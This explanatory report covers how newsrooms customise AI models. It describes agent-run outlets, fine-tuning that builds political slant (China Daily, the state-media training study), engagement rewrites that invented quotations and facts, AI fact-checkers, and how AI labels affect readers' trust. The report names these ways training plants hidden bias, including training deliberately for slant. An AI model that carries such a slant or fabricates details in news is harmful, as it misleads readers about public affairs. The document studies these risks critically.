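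Newsrooms need to retest whenever the model, the instructions or the format of the incoming stories changes. An open-weight model on the newsroom's own machines stays the same until the newsroom replaces it, which is an advantage of the BBC's approach. An update to a vendor's model can change the results of an approved prompt. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built its chatbot, and it also runs its own evaluation every two weeks.

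Each retest should use some old stories, which allow a direct comparison with the previous version, and some new ones, in case the developers have adjusted the model to suit the old ones.

### Newsrooms run largely by agents

At some small outlets, AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) do most of the work and a person intervenes at a few points. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports that a database of AI projects lists about 30 such outlets worldwide. One company now offers to automate writing, publishing and marketing for newsrooms with a single employee, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*.

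At RuntimeWire, an American outlet, founder Ryan Merket makes some of the main decisions. Merket spotted a disclosure about rogue OpenAI agents in the live transcript of a security conference, decided it was news and gave the transcript to RuntimeWire's system. The system's agents compared it with official material and existing records of the incident, and the first version of the story went online about six minutes later, three hours before Wired's. Every story carries Merket's byline because Merket is accountable for all of them.

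Italy's Redazione Zero has no human review before publication. Two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news separately each morning. The system chooses and writes the stories under a public charter, and other models check the articles and can block them. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, wrote the rules and takes responsibility for the results. The charter bans crime and court reporting and medical advice. These bans are a sensible response to a weak safeguard, since they remove many of the stories in which one error could ruin somebody's reputation or health. A general newsroom couldn't use this design without adding a human check on those subjects.

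Automated checks work best when the checker's mistakes differ from the writer's. If the writing model gets 1% of sentences wrong and the checking model catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of sentences would still be wrong at publication. But if half the errors come from something that misleads both models, such as a false press release, and the checker catches none of those but still 90% of the rest, the share rises to 0.55%. Using models from two companies may reduce the errors they share, but it won't help when both rely on the same bad source.

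Readers do some of the checking at Redazione Zero after publication. They can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Kahn's feature that an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The outlet has published four corrections, one of them for misinterpreting a fact-check. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many articles it has published and how closely people read them.

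Other outlets involve people more in checking drafts. Moj Kraj, which covers more than 124 localities in Croatia, scores its drafts automatically, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 a day pass. In Arizona, Tucson Daily Brief publishes routine summaries of other feeds automatically, but its founder edits and fact-checks every report on a town hall meeting and considers the drafts about 90% ready. At Montreal's *Journal Métro*, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies every AI-generated draft before publication. That editor hasn't reported the stories either, so each check takes longer.

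## How a customised model can build in a slant

Training can give a model a habit of slanting stories as easily as it can remove one. Checking every claim against its source doesn't reveal whether a story is fair. Every sentence would pass if a model reported a council's budget accurately but quoted the ruling party three times and left the opposition's objection to the last line.

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model write more like its examples, including any slant they have. If a newspaper's archive calls a policy "tax relief" or "a handout to the rich", training makes the model more likely to use that phrase. Constitutional AI can also build in a slant. A judge model can apply "prefer the answer that uses the government's own term" at least as easily as "prefer the answer that avoids loaded terms", and probably more consistently, because the first rule takes less judgement. Even the bad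 principles that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's researchers wrote for contrast, such as letting sponsors approve changes to copy, could serve as a constitution.

### China Daily's model

China Daily, the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, has customised a model partly to get the government's positions right. Han, Zhang and colleagues, who did the work at the newspaper, describe it in *Shaping the “Media Mind” of Large Language Models* (2025), published in the journal *China Media Technology*. The paper's English version is a machine translation, so its wording may differ in places from the Chinese.

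The paper argues that general models may not understand Chinese political terms well enough and could therefore produce biased or mistaken reports. It proposes fine-tuning to teach the model the correct formulations, so that its reports represent national positions properly and safeguard national interests. It also aims for objective, accurate reporting in a professional style and a better grasp of Chinese culture. These aims can conflict, although the paper treats them as compatible. When a government's account of an event is false, a model can't both present the official position as the newspaper's own and report accurately. The paper seems to count departing from the official position as "bias", whereas a British or Australian broadcaster would normally use the word for favouring an official position.

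General models learn mostly from English text, and a newsroom in Stockholm or Nairobi might reasonably complain that these models misunderstand local politics. But training a model on one government's documents replaces one set of assumptions with another.

The training data included white papers, policy documents, official statements and laws, as well as China Daily's own news reports, editorials and columns. The researchers added matching Chinese and English texts to improve translation. Editors and journalists labelled each item with its main facts and a positive, neutral or negative sentiment. The researchers chose a LLaMA model with 70 billion weights, alongside several commercial models, and used LoRA with a rank of 16 and three to five passes through the data.

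Han and colleagues give numerical results only for headlines. The fine-tuned LLaMA model scored 29% higher overall than the original. Accuracy improved by 13% and conciseness by 50% for newspaper headlines, and by 26% and 55% for digital ones. The scores behind these percentages aren't given, nor are the number of headlines or who rated them. The model may well write better headlines, but they could still be slanted, because a headline can be short, relevant and faithful to the story and still use the government's name for a disputed territory.

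Experienced editors and journalists also reviewed the model's output, paying particular attention to how it interpreted policy. A safety test checked for privacy violations, misinformation and "policy breaches", and the researchers added a blacklist of words. If a policy breach means a departure from the official line, this test would slant the model. The paper reports no test of whether training made the model more favourable to the government.

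China Daily has continued to invest in such tools. Its social responsibility report for 2025, *中国日报社会责任报告*, states that an international communication model called Hetu has completed its official filing, and that staff and systems called its agent platform, Luoshu, more than 7.6 million times in a year. The report doesn't state whether Hetu is the fine-tuned LLaMA model. According to China Media Project (2026), the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Qu Yingpu, wrote that state media must use new technology "on the basis of maintaining a strict hold on the political direction".

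Shared data can spread the same standard to other organisations. People's Daily's *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (2026) describes a machine for writing official documents that relies on the newspaper's "mainstream values" corpus. The newspaper's online arm has also launched a service that supplies text to media organisations for purposes such as model training. A newsroom that used such a collection would also take on another organisation's editorial choices.

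### How state media text changes a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this kind of text by giving the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 further training on plain Chinese text. They compared three collections: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same kind of English-language training in following instructions.

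After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two collections shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no, citing China's "people's democracy".

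The two kinds of state news covered similar events, so the difference most likely came from how the articles presented those events, not from their subject matter. A model trained on a newspaper's archive can therefore pick up the paper's framing as well as its facts.

The researchers didn't test China Daily's model, which is larger, and the newspaper trained it with a different method on a mixture of languages. The effect was stronger when the researchers asked questions in Chinese, so a newsroom that works in two languages should test in both.

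### Making New York Times articles more engaging

A newsroom can also create a slant by accident while aiming for something else. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, studied this with 13,508 widely shared New York Times articles from January 2019 to May 2021. (This is Mengjie Cheng, not the Sophia Cheng who proposed customised models for news reporting.)

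GPT-4o mini scored each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how polarising (politically divisive) it was. The researchers treat the polarisation score as a measure of leftward slant, since Times articles range from left-leaning to neutral. This measure is loose, because even a fair report on abortion might score highly. On about 1,000 articles, the model's scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.72 for polarisation and 0.65 for engagement).

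Among the original articles, each extra point of engagement was associated with about 1.1 extra points of polarisation, even after the researchers controlled for topic. They then asked GPT-4o mini to make each article more engaging, without mentioning politics. The average engagement score rose from 7.68 to 8.99, and average polarisation rose from 5.53 to 5.89. When they asked for a less engaging version, average engagement fell to 3.10 and average polarisation to 3.09.

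Polarisation rose only slightly on average, by about a third of a point, but some articles changed more. Articles that gained an extra point of engagement tended to gain an extra 0.56 points of polarisation.

The paper includes all three versions of one article. The original headline was "'Covid-19 Parties' Probably Didn't Involve Intentional Spread", and the engaging version's headline began "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties'". Health officials had withdrawn their claim that people were trying to catch the virus, but the new headline presents the parties as a growing trend. The rewrite also adds "The stakes are too high" to a quotation from a county health official, who says nothing of the kind in the original. Rewriting for engagement made this article inaccurate as well as possibly slanted.

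### Training for two aims at once

Cheng and colleagues tried to get the engagement without the polarisation by training Llama-3-8B in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, with the original article as the input and the engaging rewrite as the desired output. In the second, they used direct preference optimisation to train another version of the model to prefer the less polarising of two rewrites. They then used this version to score rewrites, with a higher score the more the training had raised a rewrite's probability.

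The third step was multi-objective direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs where the more engaging rewrite is the preferred one, but adjusts each pair for polarisation. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_e}\left[\beta\,(g_w - g_l) - w_p\,(r_w - r_l)\right]\right)$$

Here *g*₍w₎ and *g*₍l₎ are how much the log-probabilities of the more and less engaging rewrites have changed since the first step, and *r*₍w₎ and *r*₍l₎ are the rewrites' scores for avoiding polarisation. The weights *w*₍e₎ and *w*₍p₎, which add up to one, set the relative importance of engagement and low polarisation. If *w*₍e₎ is one, the formula becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation.

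Suppose the weights are equal and training is just beginning, so both changes are zero. If the engaging rewrite scores 0.4 lower for avoiding polarisation than the dull one, the number inside *σ* is 0.4, and the pair's training weight is 1 − *σ*(0.4), or 0.40. If it scores 0.4 higher, the training weight is 0.60. The model therefore learns more from engaging rewrites that aren't polarising.

The researchers compared this model with one trained only for engagement, using 983 articles held back for testing. Two other companies' models rated the results. The table shows the average change from the original article.

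| Rater | Training aim | Engagement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Both | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Engagement only | +1.49 | +1.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | +1.82 | +0.88 |

The second aim removed more than half of the added polarisation and about a sixth of the added engagement, according to Gemini's ratings. By Claude's ratings, about three-quarters of the added polarisation remained. In a test with 70 of the articles, 180 students found the two models' versions equally engaging and rated the two-aim version 0.43 points less polarising. Gemini and Claude both still rated the two-aim versions clearly more polarising than the originals.

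Raising the weight on polarisation reduced polarisation further, but it reduced engagement by more. The researchers trained nine versions, with the weight running from 0.1 to 0.9. Their regressions imply that going from the lowest weight to the highest cut polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1.

The training pairs may explain this. Both sets of preferences came from the same two rewrites of each article, one more engaging than the other. The less engaging rewrite was usually less polarising too, so the scorer may have learned mainly to favour dull writing. Pairs of equally lively rewrites with different slants would give it a better chance to learn the difference.

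The first step mattered more. When the researchers started with less polarising rewrites as examples, the final model reduced polarisation by 0.78 points and left engagement almost unchanged. A newsroom that wants to limit slant should therefore focus mainly on the examples the model imitates, and adjust the weights only after that.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to produce a slant on purpose. They took 5,656 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same stories, and trained a model to turn the centre version into the left-leaning one. Its articles scored 1.29 points further left than the centre versions. Adding an equally weighted preference for right-leaning coverage reduced the difference to 0.16. The researchers point out that the same method could serve a conservative outlet. They also think a publisher could reach any level of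 slant by adjusting the weights, though they report results for only one setting in this experiment.

Using a prompt would be simpler than customising a model, but ChatGPT's output hardly changed when the prompt gave the two aims different weights. A newer model might follow such instructions better.

Accuracy needs a separate check. The researchers read all 983 generated articles and found signs of hallucination in 3%. That figure looks low given their printed example, an article about coronavirus tests for the US Senate. In the two-aim model's version, the House of Representatives had obtained a rapid-testing kit and the congressional doctor's office hadn't been in touch with Senate officials. Neither claim appears in the original as printed, in which the doctor briefs senior Republican officials on a conference call. The model may have had a longer text to work from, but an editor would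 want to see that text before accepting the 3% figure.

### Objectivity as a training target

Bai and colleagues gave transparency as one reason for constitutional AI. Anyone can read a short list of principles to see what a model's makers wanted, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of human preference labels. If a newsroom's model followed such a list, readers could object to a particular rule and editors could change it. Outsiders can criticise the aims of China Daily's model, for example, because the newspaper's staff published them.

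*FAccT-Checked*, by Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, supports part of this argument. They favour recording who decided what before a newsroom adopts a system, so that people can trace a disputed result to an editorial choice instead of just blaming "the model". But they are much more doubtful that training gives a model a newsroom's values. A model can copy a newspaper's vocabulary and how it orders information, and journalists may then assume that the text also reflects the newspaper's judgement. That assumption is normally sensible, because an editor has usually seen copy written in the house style.

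Impartiality is especially hard to write down as a rule. Suppose a council votes to close a library, and the source material quotes the council leader, an opposition councillor and a residents' group. One editor might give all three equal space. Another might give the leader less, because the leader's party has already won the vote, and a third might give the leader more, because the party has to justify the decision. Each editor could sincerely claim to follow the same principle. If the newsroom trains its model on thousands of such choices made by a judge model, readers won't be able to tell from the published principle which approach the judge model used.

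Defenders of published standards can reply that a newsroom could publish the judge's choices too. This would help a lot, but copyright or confidential sources might prevent the newsroom from releasing the full texts. The judge's explanations would be less useful. Sorrentino and colleagues warn that a statement such as "this framing serves the public interest" can reassure a journalist without showing how the model arrived at the framing.

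An archive raises a different problem, because its framing may have gone unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues' main experiment assumes that the original Times articles already have the slant the publisher wants, so success means preserving it. That assumption is reasonable for a business study, but a newsroom that wants to be impartial has to examine its old coverage first. It can then drop or rewrite the worst examples, but it can only correct the faults it recognises.

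Critics also worry that customised models will make coverage more uniform. Ten reporters might approach the library story in several ways, while a model trained on one standard would tend to approach every closure alike. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research in which experts, including journalists, came up with fewer new ideas when they started from a machine's suggestions. One reply is that stylebooks and editors already make a newspaper's coverage more uniform, and that a consistent fault is easier to find and fix. This is convincing for wording but less so for a story's angle, because a different reporter might have noticed something everyone else missed.

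Drafting the principles with editors would reveal some of these disagreements but wouldn't settle them. A newsroom can avoid many of them by training the model on narrower rules, such as "Include the accused person's reply if the source contains one". Editors can then decide case by case how much space each side deserves.

### Checking for slant

The easiest check is to publish the constitution, as Anthropic has done for Claude. A newsroom should also describe its training data and publish its prompts, since either can introduce a slant that the constitution doesn't mention. Readers would still learn only what the newsroom intended.

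Testers can check for slant by giving the model two copies of a story that differ only in the political party. One copy of a council report might say that a Labour councillor claimed £900 in taxi fares, and the other that a Conservative councillor did. If the model writes that one "admitted" the claims and the other "explained" them, the party may be the reason. The difference may also be chance, because a model's wording can vary each time it runs, so the test needs many pairs.

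People who don't know the purpose of the test can then judge which councillor gets kinder treatment. If the model has no slant, each party's councillor should be treated more kindly in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, a split of 61 to 39 would be enough to reject an even split at the usual 5% level. The newsroom would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller lean of 55% to 45%.

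The test works best with invented councillors, because a model's training data may include a real politician's party, and a mismatch with the party given in the test could affect the output. The test can't detect a slant in the newsroom's choice of stories to give the model.

Han and colleagues report no party-swap test, and Cheng and colleagues don't list one among their robustness checks. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's bias benchmark doesn't cover political parties. Waight and colleagues ran a related test on commercial models, asking the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

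They also compared their trained models with the original, which is the most direct way to measure what training changed. China Daily could have done the same with the two models it used for the headline test. But the original model isn't neutral either. In a large public collection of Chinese training text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. A fine-tuned model could therefore match its original and still favour the government.

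Outside raters can judge where the model ended up as well as how far it moved. Cheng and colleagues used students, a hired rater and two AI models, which is more than China Daily reports. However, the students all came from one American university. A newsroom should recruit supporters of each main party and report their ratings separately. If Labour and Conservative voters each think a story is unfair to their own side, the average rating might suggest balance, but an editor would still want to know what each group objected to.

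## Corrections of false claims and readers' trust

A model can write accurate, balanced copy and still leave readers believing a rumour or distrusting the newspaper that debunked it. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, but few involved a newsroom. Most of the customised models tested were general models given a search tool and careful instructions.

### A retrieval system against Community Notes

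*Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* describes MUSE, a system that customises GPT-4 through retrieval, with no further training. Given a post on X, MUSE writes several search queries so that it can look up each claim separately and ignore emojis and opinions. It discards irrelevant pages and takes evidence from the rest, starting with the publishers that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as most factual and least politically biased. It stops when two pages refute the post or no acceptable pages remain. GPT-4 then writes a correction from that evidence, with links. If the post includes a picture, other programs describe it, read any text in it and identify public figures.

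The researchers tested MUSE on 247 posts from 2021 to 2023. Each already had at least two notes from volunteers, one that users had rated highly and one with an average rating. Ten fact-checking experts scored the corrections on a 10-point scale without knowing who or what had written them.

| Correction | Overall quality | Completely factual | Identified everything accurate and inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
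| MUSE | 8.1 | 74% | 61% |
| Highly rated volunteer notes | 6.3 | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.9 | 45% | 38% |

MUSE did much better than the volunteers, even though it could use only web pages that were already online when the post appeared, while the volunteers wrote their notes an average of 14 hours later. But about a quarter of its corrections were not completely factual, so a news organisation would still need an editor to check them before publishing them.

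GPT-4 alone was a fairly weak baseline because it couldn't search the web, and about half of its links led to missing pages. The researchers later tested GPT-5.5, again without search, and estimated that 43% of its references were broken or irrelevant, compared with 2% for MUSE. Neither test included a current model with its own web search, which a journalist would probably use today. The results are good evidence that retrieval helps, but they don't show that MUSE's way of ranking publishers is better than an ordinary search.

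Like other retrieval systems, MUSE may find too little evidence about breaking news, and the researchers didn't systematically test whether its responses disclose this.

### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if enough users rate it helpful, including users who normally disagree with one another. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such system for three months from November 2025. Grok-4-fast gathered the evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. Both are general models, so the customisation was again in the search and the instructions.

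They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. They counted "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

Even so, only 13% of the AI notes were rated well enough to appear publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then a volunteer had often written a note and started collecting ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same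 post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time.

Raters could also tag notes to explain their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But raters who had reservations about a note tagged it as unnecessary more often if an AI had written it (37% against 26%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They tagged AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. The AI notes seem to have done better on sourcing and tone, but nothing in the ratings suggests that they were more accurate.

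X's largest AI writer of Community Notes combines Grok 4.20, a general model with a long prompt, and CN Grok, which SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, the system wrote 52% of the notes that earned public display while taking up only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Only about one in ten of the notes it submitted earned public display.

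When both models produced an acceptable note, the system submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. This is close to the experiment a newsroom would want, in which the public judges a trained model against a general one with good instructions. But Miller and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so it is unknown how much the extra training contributed.

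A newsroom that copied CN Grok's training would have to check accuracy separately. Approval from people who usually disagree helps guard against slant, but both sides can approve a note that is wrong.

### A small model that scores reliability

A model can score an article's reliability instead of writing a correction. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) built TrueGL-1B by fine-tuning an IBM model with about a billion weights to rate text from 0.1 (completely unreliable) to 1.0 (perfectly reliable).

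They needed scores for more than 140,000 training examples, so they started with ratings of the outlets from three organisations, including NewsGuard. Most of the examples came out between 0.8 and 1.0. To get lower scores, the researchers damaged some of the texts and calculated each label as

$$\text{label} = \text{outlet rating} \times \text{share of information kept}$$

Three LLMs estimated how much information remained after each kind of alteration. They estimated that replacing words with their opposites left 40%, changing or deleting numbers left 50%, and repeating words left 95%. An article from an outlet rated 0.9 would score 0.45 with altered numbers and about 0.86 with repeated words.

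On 500 recent articles, TrueGL-1B's scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.10. On articles about the 2024 election, the average error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for small models without the training. No outlet appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model couldn't do well just by memorising which outlets were good.

These errors, which look small, are measured against labels that don't record whether a particular article is true. An undamaged article gets its outlet's rating, so a false story in a highly rated newspaper would get a high label, and an accurate story in a low-rated one would get a low label. The damaged articles are often clumsy, and the model may have learned to recognise clumsiness. Readers most need help with well-written stories that contain one false claim, but these resemble neither kind of training example. The basic version also doesn't look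 anything up.

A second model, which the researchers didn't fine-tune, receives the score and writes an explanation for it. To test this model, they changed the score it received, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and the explanation shifted to match in 89% of cases. Chandra and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations are consistent with the scores. It is also a good reason not to rely on the explanations, because the second model will usually justify the score it receives even when the score is wrong.

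### What a fact-check does to beliefs

Good corrections are useful only if readers respond to them sensibly. Researchers often measure this with discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested discernment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, fact-checks by people, or none.

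ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about the rest. People who had to view its fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than those who saw none, though the difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help, and the harm named in the paper's title occurred in particular cases. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 13 points. Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points, although there were only two such headlines.

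Current models are much better at recognising true headlines. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used GPT-5.1 with web search in two experiments with 705 Americans. They made two chatbots, one limited to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the matching ideology. Both could also cite fact-checking sites. The chatbots correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones.

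Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a chatbot. The table gives the average changes in the first experiment.

| Chatbot's verdict | Trust in true headlines | Trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | −0.78 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | +0.45 |

The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. Liberals generally accepted corrections from the right-leaning one, and conservatives from the left-leaning one. But a wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust by about as much as a correct one increased it. If a chatbot is right about true headlines with probability *a*, and "unverifiable" verdicts are left out, the average change in trust is

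$$0.93a - 0.96(1-a)$$

This is positive when *a* is above about 0.51. At 90% accuracy, trust in true headlines rises by 0.74 on average, a clear benefit. But readers who get the other 10% of verdicts are still misled, and they aren't told which verdicts are wrong. A newsroom therefore has to know which claims its model gets wrong as well as how many.

He and colleagues had no group that saw human fact-checks, so their results can't be ranked against the 18-point gain in the earlier experiment. They also had no group that simply rated the headlines twice, and some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

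Longer conversations can change firmly held beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalyses two experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a dialogue with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 17 and 13 points more than a control condition did. However, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true news from false.

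Later work by Costello's group, cited by He and colleagues, found that LLMs were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. A newsroom that chose its model by how many minds it changed could therefore end up with one that is equally convincing when it is wrong.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Rebuilding trust*, Koloff distinguishes trust, which is subjective, from trustworthiness, which depends on an outlet's standards and the quality of its reporting. People often trust sources that confirm their view of the world, even when those sources are inaccurate. Customising a model is meant to make an outlet more trustworthy, but readers may not trust it more as a result. An accurate correction could even reduce trust in a newspaper among people who liked the false claim.

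Readers can also trust a story, an outlet and the news in general to different degrees. Someone might doubt one report in a newspaper they rely on, or rely on that newspaper while thinking journalists are mostly dishonest. According to Koloff, only 40% of people globally say they trust most news most of the time. That figure measures trust in news generally, which a single newsroom's model is unlikely to change. Most of the experiments measure trust in one story or headline, minutes after people read it.

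Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports that 21% of the 5,397 British adults in an Ofcom survey had used AI for news in the past month. The survey measured use rather than trust, and people may use a chatbot because it is quick while doubting much of what it tells them. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in six countries, only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people.

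### Labels and the penalty for using AI

Readers usually need a label to know that AI was involved. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which collected 2,318 judgements, participants couldn't distinguish text from six LLM families from human writing, regardless of model size. Readers are therefore unlikely to notice when a newsroom switches to a better model.

AI labels tend to reduce readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Longoni and colleagues found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as written by AI, even when the headlines were true. Toff and Simon found that readers trusted labelled articles less, even though they judged them to be just as accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust, which is encouraging for newsrooms with a retrieval system that already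 keeps track of them.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, investigated the reason for this skepticism in two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, regardless of whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole headline without supervision, not that the headline was false.

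If that assumption causes the penalty, a label that mentions human review should reduce it. Prajod and colleagues tested labels of different lengths with 40 people recruited around a research institute, and analysed results from 34. An AI had edited or largely written every article. Some participants saw a one-line label, and others saw a detailed one that described what the AI had done, said a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. All participants also read articles with no label. The trust scores in the table are out of 15.

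| Label | Trust in political articles | Trust in lifestyle articles | Trust in the outlet | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.57 | 9.94 | 9.91 | 50% |
| One line | 10.70 | 10.16 | 10.31 | 44% |
| Detailed | 10.69 | 9.18 | 9.89 | 28% |

The one-line label did not measurably reduce trust. The detailed label reduced trust in lifestyle articles, despite its assurance about human review, but barely changed trust in political articles or in the outlet. Subscriptions fell most when the detailed label described heavy use of AI. Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label when they saw both.

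The study is too small to settle how a newsroom should word its labels. Everybody read the unlabelled articles first, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the drop. The detailed label also differed from the short one in several ways, and its description of the AI's work may have done more harm than its mention of a human reviewer did good. To isolate the effect of mentioning the reviewer, researchers would have to compare two labels that differ only in that sentence. The six people excluded from the analysis hadn't noticed or read the label in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it.

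Other results suggest that the penalty is limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that the labels had few effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. In the MUSE study, telling people whether a correction came from a person or an AI didn't significantly change how trustworthy they found it. However, people who weren't told the source were slightly more likely to recognise the post as misleading, mainly with weaker corrections.

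The BBC (2025) labels its use of AI with the heading "How we used AI" beside a plain hexagon, and readers can open a dropdown for an explanation and a link to the BBC's approach to AI. The BBC avoided the common sparkle icon because people interpret it in very different ways. Its audiences wanted to know how and why it used AI, what they gained from it and whether staff remained in control. They also preferred to see the label before the content, so that they wouldn't feel duped afterwards.

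The BBC started labelling with live sports pages and doesn't plan to label minor uses such as grammar checks, since readers would soon ignore labels that appeared everywhere. Most of Prajod's participants who preferred the one-line label suggested a similar design, with details available on request. The BBC hasn't published figures on whether its label affects trust.

### Rewording headlines for political opponents

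A newsroom could also use a model to make its stories more acceptable to people who distrust the newsroom. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tried this in two preregistered experiments, using OpenAI's o3-mini to reword ten opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel.

In the first experiment, the model replaced emotive words in headlines with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The 176 conservative participants trusted the reworded headlines no more than the originals.

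In the second, the model could restructure sentences and present the issue differently. It now described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among 176 conservatives and by 0.16 points among 172 liberals. Liberals were the channel's natural audience, and they didn't seem to find the new versions watered down.

But the more successful rewording also changed what the headlines claimed. When other conservatives compared the two versions side by side, they judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or altered 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The Trump headline originally stated the columnist's own view, but the reworded version reports that somebody holds that view, without saying who. A newspaper that reworded its headlines this way could gain trust while becoming less clear, and arguably less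 trustworthy. The experiment measured trust only in the headlines, so it's unknown whether conservatives would have trusted MSNBC more.

Feroz and Kunst also asked LLMs to answer as if they were the participants. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that the word swaps would increase trust, but the swaps had no detectable effect on real people. A newsroom therefore shouldn't use simulated readers to decide whether a change will win trust.

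### When lower trust brings more readers

Readers can lose some trust in a newspaper without abandoning it. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen, 2025) reports a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The newspaper showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news slightly less, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. But their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5%, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers.

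The researchers' explanation is that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even if people trust it a little less than before. The finding is stronger evidence about behaviour than the subscription question in Prajod's study, because these readers were deciding whether to spend their own money on a real newspaper. But the fakes were made by other people, and readers might react differently if they learned that the newspaper had used AI to write its own stories.

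### Accuracy that readers can't see

No published experiment appears to have compared readers' trust in news from customised and general models. The closest is the test of MUSE's corrections with 988 Americans. Experts had scored MUSE 37% higher than GPT-4 alone, but ordinary readers found the two almost equally trustworthy. Readers rated MUSE 8% higher and GPT-4 6% higher than average volunteer notes, which put the two about a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale.

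MUSE may still have been better than GPT-4 at correcting what people believed. After reading MUSE's corrections, people were more confident that the post was misleading, and their average rating rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7. GPT-4's corrections produced no significant change. The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether MUSE's effect was larger than GPT-4's. If it was, MUSE did more to correct people's beliefs without noticeably improving their trust in it.

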